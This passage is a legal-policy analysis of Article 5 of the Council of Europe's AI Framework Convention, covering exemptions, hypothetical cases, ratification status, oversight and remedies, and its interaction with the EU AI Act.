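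By contrast, eleven civil society organisations called in July 2023 for equal treatment of public and private entities and no exemption for defence or national security, in Digitale Gesellschaft's *Negotiations of Council of Europe [Framework] Convention on AI* (2023). In March 2024, more than 90 organisations supported ECNL's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (2024), which warned that making coverage of companies optional would give them "a blank check". AlgorithmWatch, one of the signatories, argued that "national security" was vague enough to include face recognition in public spaces, border control and the scanning of social media profiles.

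The final text adopted neither side's default. A state that chooses "other appropriate measures" must still address the risks, so the term "opt-out", which *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us* on the political science blog The Loop uses for this option, is misleading. Ævarsdóttir nevertheless considered the unequal treatment "a significant loophole", because private entities develop and deploy many AI systems. The committee she wrote for urged member states to apply the treaty fully to private actors. It also proposed allowing restrictions for security or defence only where "necessary" and deleting the separate defence exclusion, but the adopted treaty contains neither change.

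In May 2025, the Swiss government defended the flexible wording on private actors in a reply to parliament, published in datenrecht.ch's *Interpellation Marti (25.3199)*. It said the wording would allow more countries to ratify, because countries, especially those outside Europe, protect fundamental rights through different legal systems. The Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty* doubted that this would work for the United States, because it was hard to imagine the Senate ratifying any major new human rights treaty.

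All five countries that had threatened not to sign have now signed, and the compromise may well be the reason. None has ratified the Convention, so it does not yet bind them.

The critics are right that the treaty sets no clear minimum for what a state must do about companies. Their objection to "blanket" exemptions is stronger for defence than for national security, because the final text on national security at least refers to human rights and democracy. AlgorithmWatch's examples are not automatically exempt either, since the treaty still covers ordinary policing. But the treaty does not define national security, so a government has considerable room to invoke it.

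### Five hypothetical cases

If a justice ministry uses AI to assign cases to judges, Article 5 applies in full, regardless of the state's declaration, because the ministry is a public authority. The same is true if the ministry hires a company to run the software. The declaration could matter only for work the company did independently, such as developing a general product before the ministry became a customer.

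A company that sells fabricated videos of election candidates is a private actor, so how a party must deal with it depends on that party's declaration. If Norway ratifies, it will need measures under Article 5 that seek to prevent such videos from undermining elections. The EU has promised to do the same through the AI Act for services offered or used in the EU. Ukraine could choose a different response, perhaps stricter enforcement of election law or an industry code. But if a minister secretly commissioned the videos, the company would be acting for a public authority, and Article 5 would apply in full in all three.

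The declaration also matters for a social media platform that uses AI to rank political posts. The Explanatory Report lists "algorithmic content selection" among the uses that could affect the integrity of democratic processes, so no Party could dismiss the ranking as irrelevant. A state that followed Norway's approach would need measures that seek to protect fair access to public debate. A state with a declaration like Ukraine's might try to rely on the platform's voluntary promises. This would be hard to defend if most voters used the platform, because Article 1(2) requires measures that match the risk, whichever option the state has chosen.

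An intelligence service that profiles opposition politicians is a public authority, so the declaration on private actors is irrelevant. Whether Article 5 applies depends on whether the profiling protects national security. If the government only wants material for its next campaign, the profiling is not exempt and Article 5 applies. If the service has evidence that one politician works for a foreign power, investigating that person is probably exempt.

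The exemption is hard to apply to a service that has a real security concern but profiles the whole opposition. Such profiling is hardly compatible with respect for democratic processes. If that respect is a condition of the exemption, the service loses the exemption and Article 5 applies. If it is only an expectation, the state has acted contrary to the understanding in Article 3(2), but Article 5 still does not apply. The Explanatory Report says that exempt activities "must" respect democratic processes, but not what follows if they do not. The removal of "if" after December 2023 slightly favours reading respect as an expectation.

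A laboratory might test an unreleased AI model designed to change people's political views. If it tests the model only on simulated voters, the research exclusion applies. If it secretly releases the model's messages into a real online debate before a referendum, the test could interfere with democracy, so the Convention applies even if no one changes their vote. A state university running such a test would probably fall under Article 3(1)(a). If the laboratory is private, the state's duties would depend on the declaration that state has made. In the EU, those duties could also depend on whether the test counts as "using" the system, since the EU's declaration does not mention development.

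## Can anyone make a state comply with Article 5?

Nobody can yet make a state comply with Article 5, because the Convention is not in force. Under Article 30, it enters into force three to four months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026) but is not a member state. According to the Council of Europe's treaty register, the Convention therefore still needed four ratifications on 23 October 2026, at least three of them from member states. Even if all four had come the next day, it could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027.

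Some websites misreport the Convention's status. *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) was updated in August 2025 to say that the Convention would enter into force that November. It listed the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the states that had ratified. The register shows no ratification by any of the three, and France has not signed.

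### Who might ratify next?

Fifteen of the 21 signatories are member states of the Council of Europe. None of the 15 belongs to the EU, whose members have so far left it to the EU to join the Convention. Unless another member state signs, the three member-state ratifications still needed must come from this group, which includes the United Kingdom, Norway, Ukraine and Switzerland.

Switzerland has published the clearest plan to ratify. The Swiss Federal Council announced its intention in *AI regulation* (2025). In *Regulation of AI*, the Swiss Federal Chancellery promised a bill for public consultation by the end of 2026, but the consultation has slipped to spring 2027. The draft will include rules on supervision and risk assessment, according to the page *Artificial intelligence* from OFCOM, the communications office. Parliament must then debate the bill, so Switzerland is unlikely to be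 among the next to ratify.

The European Parliament voted in favour before the EU ratified the Convention. AlgeriaTech's *Why This Treaty Is Different from Everything Before It* dates the vote to 11 March 2026, but the article is a weak source because it also says the Convention has more than 50 other signatories.

The United States signed the Convention in September 2024, under President Biden. The Trump administration has not ratified it, but the signature still stood in October 2026. General treaty law requires signatories not to defeat a treaty's purpose until they make clear that they will not join, but signing alone does not oblige them to adopt measures under Article 5.

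### What other governments could do

Once the Convention is in force, representatives of the Parties will meet in a Conference of the Parties. Article 23 allows the Conference to identify problems, hold public hearings and recommend how to interpret the treaty. It could, for instance, recommend that "used to undermine" should include unintended harm. According to the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, such recommendations are not legally binding, but Parties should take them into account in good faith. The Conference cannot declare that a state has breached Article 5 or impose a penalty.

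It is not quite clear when the Conference can meet, because the Council of Europe treaty and its Explanatory Report differ. The Explanatory Report says that the Conference "can only be convened" if a majority of Parties or the Committee of Ministers asks. Under Article 23(3) of the treaty, the Secretary General of the Council of Europe must convene it "whenever necessary and, in any case," on such a request. The treaty's wording prevails over the report's, so the Secretary General could call a meeting without a request.

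Each Party must send the Conference a report within two years of becoming a Party, and "periodically" after that (Article 24). The report must describe how the Party applies the Convention to public authorities and how it deals with private actors. That includes how it carries out Article 5, although Article 24 does not name it. A Party could reasonably leave out anything it considers exempt as national security or defence. Article 24 does not require the Party to publish the report or let anyone outside the government check it.

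The Conference could fill some of these gaps, because it decides the format and process for reports. It might require Parties to publish them, or ask two governments to question a third about its report. However, it must do so under rules of procedure that the Parties adopt by consensus, which the Explanatory Report defines as the absence of sustained objection. A single government could therefore block stronger rules for all Parties by maintaining its objection.

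If one Party accuses another of breaching Article 5, Article 29 requires them to seek a settlement through negotiation or "any other peaceful means of their choice". They may turn to the Conference, which can only offer non-binding help. The Convention gives no court jurisdiction over such disputes. The Parties could agree to go to the International Court of Justice or an arbitrator, but a government accused of manipulating its own judiciary has little reason to agree. Other governments may also hesitate to accuse it because they have trade and security interests to protect, and their own use of software in courts could be challenged in turn.

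### National oversight bodies

Article 26 requires each Party to have at least one "effective" mechanism to oversee compliance with the Convention. The mechanism must work independently and impartially and have the necessary powers, expertise and resources. A government can create a new body or give the task to an existing one, such as a data protection authority or a human rights institution.

The oversight mechanism is the Convention's most promising tool for Article 5, because it must oversee all the obligations in the treaty, including those that protect institutions rather than individuals. But the Explanatory Report interprets independence loosely, as "a sufficient degree of distance" from the relevant people in the executive and legislature, and allows oversight functions to be "embedded within particular government bodies". A unit inside a justice ministry might formally qualify if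 the officials who buy the ministry's software could not give it orders. It would still depend on the same minister as those officials for its budget, and probably for its staff's careers.

The Convention does not say which powers are "necessary" for an oversight body. A body that could only read a ministry's documents and write to the minister would have trouble stopping a breach. To oversee compliance with Article 5 effectively, it would probably need access to the software and its records, and the power to suspend a system or take the ministry to court.

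### A ministry that chooses the judges

Suppose a justice ministry introduces software to distribute cases among judges. The ministry says the software balances workloads, but it steers claims against the government to judges the minister trusts. A construction firm sues over an unpaid government contract, gets one of these judges and loses.

This is a clear case of using AI to undermine judicial independence, but the Convention does not give the firm a right to complain about a breach of Article 5. Article 14 requires accessible and effective remedies only "for violations of human rights", so the firm needs a human right to rely on. Even then, a Party must provide only the remedies that its international obligations already require.

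The firm has a right under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights to a hearing by an independent and impartial tribunal established by law. It would first have to go through the national courts. It could then apply to the European Court of Human Rights within four months of the final decision.

The Strasbourg court has found violations of Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights in cases where an official chose who would hear a case. In *DMD Group v Slovakia* (2010), the president of a district court had taken over a company's case and decided it himself. In *Miracle Europe v Hungary* (2016), the head of the national judicial office had moved a case to a different court. Neither case involved AI, but it should make no difference whether an official picks the judge directly or uses software to do it.

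The harder problem is finding out whether a system assigned a case to a judge fairly, because the losing party sees only one judge and one judgment, which look the same either way. Article 14(2) helps by requiring Parties to ensure that information about systems that could "significantly affect human rights" is documented, and that affected people can get enough of it to contest a decision. But the Explanatory Report lets each Party decide whether a system's effect is significant and allows exceptions for security and public order.

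Others could also try to challenge the software:

| Who | On what basis | Where | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The construction firm | right to an independent tribunal established by law | national courts, then Strasbourg | proving that the software steered the case |
| A judge who no longer receives such cases | national rules on assigning cases | national courts or a judicial council | may have no personal right to particular cases |
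| A civil liberties group | national law, if it allows complaints in the public interest | oversight body or national courts | Strasbourg normally hears only victims |
| Another Party | Article 5 itself | negotiation or the Conference of the Parties | no binding decision without the accused state's consent |

The gap is widest where no private person loses anything. If the software steers a dispute between parliament and the government over control of the budget, the damage to the separation of powers may be greater than in the firm's case. But a parliament's constitutional powers are not civil rights protected by Article 6, so the European Court of Human Rights would probably not hear the complaint. Whether anyone could challenge the assignment would depend on the country's own constitution.

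### How Strasbourg could use the Convention

The European Court of Human Rights can rule only on breaches of the European Convention on Human Rights and its protocols, so it could not find a state in breach of Article 5 of the AI Convention. But it can use other treaties to interpret human rights. In *Demir and Baykara v Turkey* (2008), it interpreted the freedom to join a trade union using international labour and social rights treaties, including provisions that Turkey had not accepted.

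In the construction firm's case, the judges might cite the AI Convention as evidence of what a careful state does before it lets software assign cases. If the ministry had never tested the system, that would count against the state. The judges could cite the Convention this way even if the state had not ratified it or, strictly speaking, even if it were not in force.

The effects are likely to be modest for two reasons. A treaty with one ratification is weak evidence of a shared European standard, though 15 member states have signed it. And according to the Explanatory Report, the AI Convention is not meant to create new human rights obligations, which a government would surely quote in its defence. In any case, the Strasbourg court has no jurisdiction over the five signatories outside Europe's human rights system: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay.

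### Checking systems before they do harm

Because remedies for damage to democracy are so limited, preventing it is especially important. Article 16 requires each Party to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must apply repeatedly over a system's life and include monitoring and documentation. Where appropriate, they must also require testing before a system's first use and after significant changes.

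Counting the claims against the government that each judge receives would be a simple, useful test of the ministry's software. If the software divides 100 such claims among ten judges at random, each should receive about ten. Chance would almost never give one judge 40, so someone would have to explain that result. The Explanatory Report suggests that testing may include giving independent auditors access to parts of a system. An outside auditor would matter here because the ministry already knows whether the assignments are random and has a reason to hide it if they aren't.

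A Party can choose how to organise the assessments. It may assess systems through regulation, by sorting them into risk categories, or leave the assessments to the people who build and use the systems. It may also require individual assessments only for certain types of system. A government that exempted systems used in court administration would have to defend that choice, but would be the first to judge whether it was reasonable.

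To help with assessments, the CAI adopted a method called HUDERIA in November 2024. Assessors first examine the context in which the system will operate and decide whether the system needs a closer look. They then consult the people it may affect, estimate how serious, widespread, reversible and probable the possible harms are, and plan how to reduce them. HUDERIA is not binding, and Parties can use or develop another method. It gives an honest official a good list of questions, but the reliability of the answers depends on the people who fill them in.

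Article 16(4) requires each Party to assess the need for a moratorium, a ban or other measures on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with democracy or the rule of law. The Explanatory Report says that each Party decides what is incompatible and whether a ban is the right response. It advises bans only for unacceptable risks, with regular reviews so that a government can lift them. A parliament could use Article 16(4) to demand that the government explain why it has not banned AI that predicts how individual judges will rule. But if the government sees no incompatibility, the Convention gives nobody the power to overrule it.

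### The EU's AI Act

The EU plans to rely mainly on its AI Act to apply the Convention to companies. Two of the Act's high-risk categories cover subjects similar to Article 5's. One covers AI that helps judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. The other covers AI intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote, but excludes tools used only for a campaign's internal organisation. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. Public bodies must usually assess how such systems will affect fundamental rights before using them.

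The ministry's software might fall outside these rules. It chooses a judge but does not interpret facts or law, so on a literal reading it does not fit the court category. A regulator could read the category more broadly, since the choice of judge may well affect the judgment. Article 5 would apply to the software on either reading.

According to the National Law Review, an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the courts and elections categories, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. If the Convention entered into force in the spring of 2027, Article 5 would bind the EU for several months before these duties applied. In the meantime, the EU would have to rely on the Act's existing bans and on other laws.

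The Act's transparency duties, which the amendment did not move to those dates, are more relevant to public debate. Makers of systems that generate content must mark their output so that software can detect it, and anyone who uses AI professionally to produce a deepfake must generally disclose this. These duties help voters judge what they see, which is an aim of Article 5(2). They are less useful against a foreign group that does not intend to label its fabrications.

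The Convention has no court with compulsory jurisdiction, but EU member states are subject to one, the EU's Court of Justice. International agreements that the EU concludes bind its member states under EU law, and the European Commission can take a member state to the court for ignoring one. In 2004, the Commission won such a case against France, which had failed to meet its duties under a protocol on pollution of the Mediterranean. Once the Convention is in force, the Commission could probably do the same for Article 5, at least in areas of EU competence. But the article's vague wording would make a breach hard to prove, and nobody can force the Commission to bring a case.

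### What if the government is the threat?

The Convention relies on governments to restrain the use of AI against democracy, but several of the risks in its Explanatory Report come mainly from governments. If a ministry used AI software to steer cases to chosen judges, for example, its own government would designate the oversight body, write the report to the Conference and decide whether to ban the software. If other governments criticised it, it could withdraw from the Convention under Article 35. Withdrawal requires only a notification and takes effect after three to four months.

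A treaty can impose broad duties and still have independent experts check whether states comply. The Council of Europe's 1995 framework convention on national minorities also leaves states wide choice, but a committee of independent experts examines their reports, visits the countries and publishes its opinions. The AI Convention has no such committee. Article 23(6) allows the Conference to propose ways of bringing in outside expertise, which could lead to a similar committee, but only if the governments want it.

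The case for reporting and peer review is stronger when a government is careless than when it is hostile. Many harmful systems probably come from officials who want to save money and never ask how the software affects access to justice. A duty to report forces someone to ask, and opposition politicians and journalists can use the answer. A government that cares about its reputation may also fix a problem when its peers raise it.

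Domestic courts can do more, since they can order a ministry to switch a system off. They would rarely apply Article 5 directly, because it is addressed to states and too general to settle most cases, but they can interpret national laws on judges and elections in light of it. However, a government that wants to control its courts will weaken this check first.

Outside pressure can have some effect on a government hostile to judicial independence, as it did in Poland. In October 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day because it had not suspended a disciplinary chamber that threatened judges' independence. The Polish parliament abolished the chamber the following year, but disputes over its replacement and the wider judicial reforms continued. The order was binding, and the EU could deduct the money from Poland's funding. Neither is possible under the AI Convention.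 A similar government in Norway or Ukraine would face binding judgments from the European Court of Human Rights, but no comparable fines. One in Japan or the United States would answer mainly to its own courts and voters.
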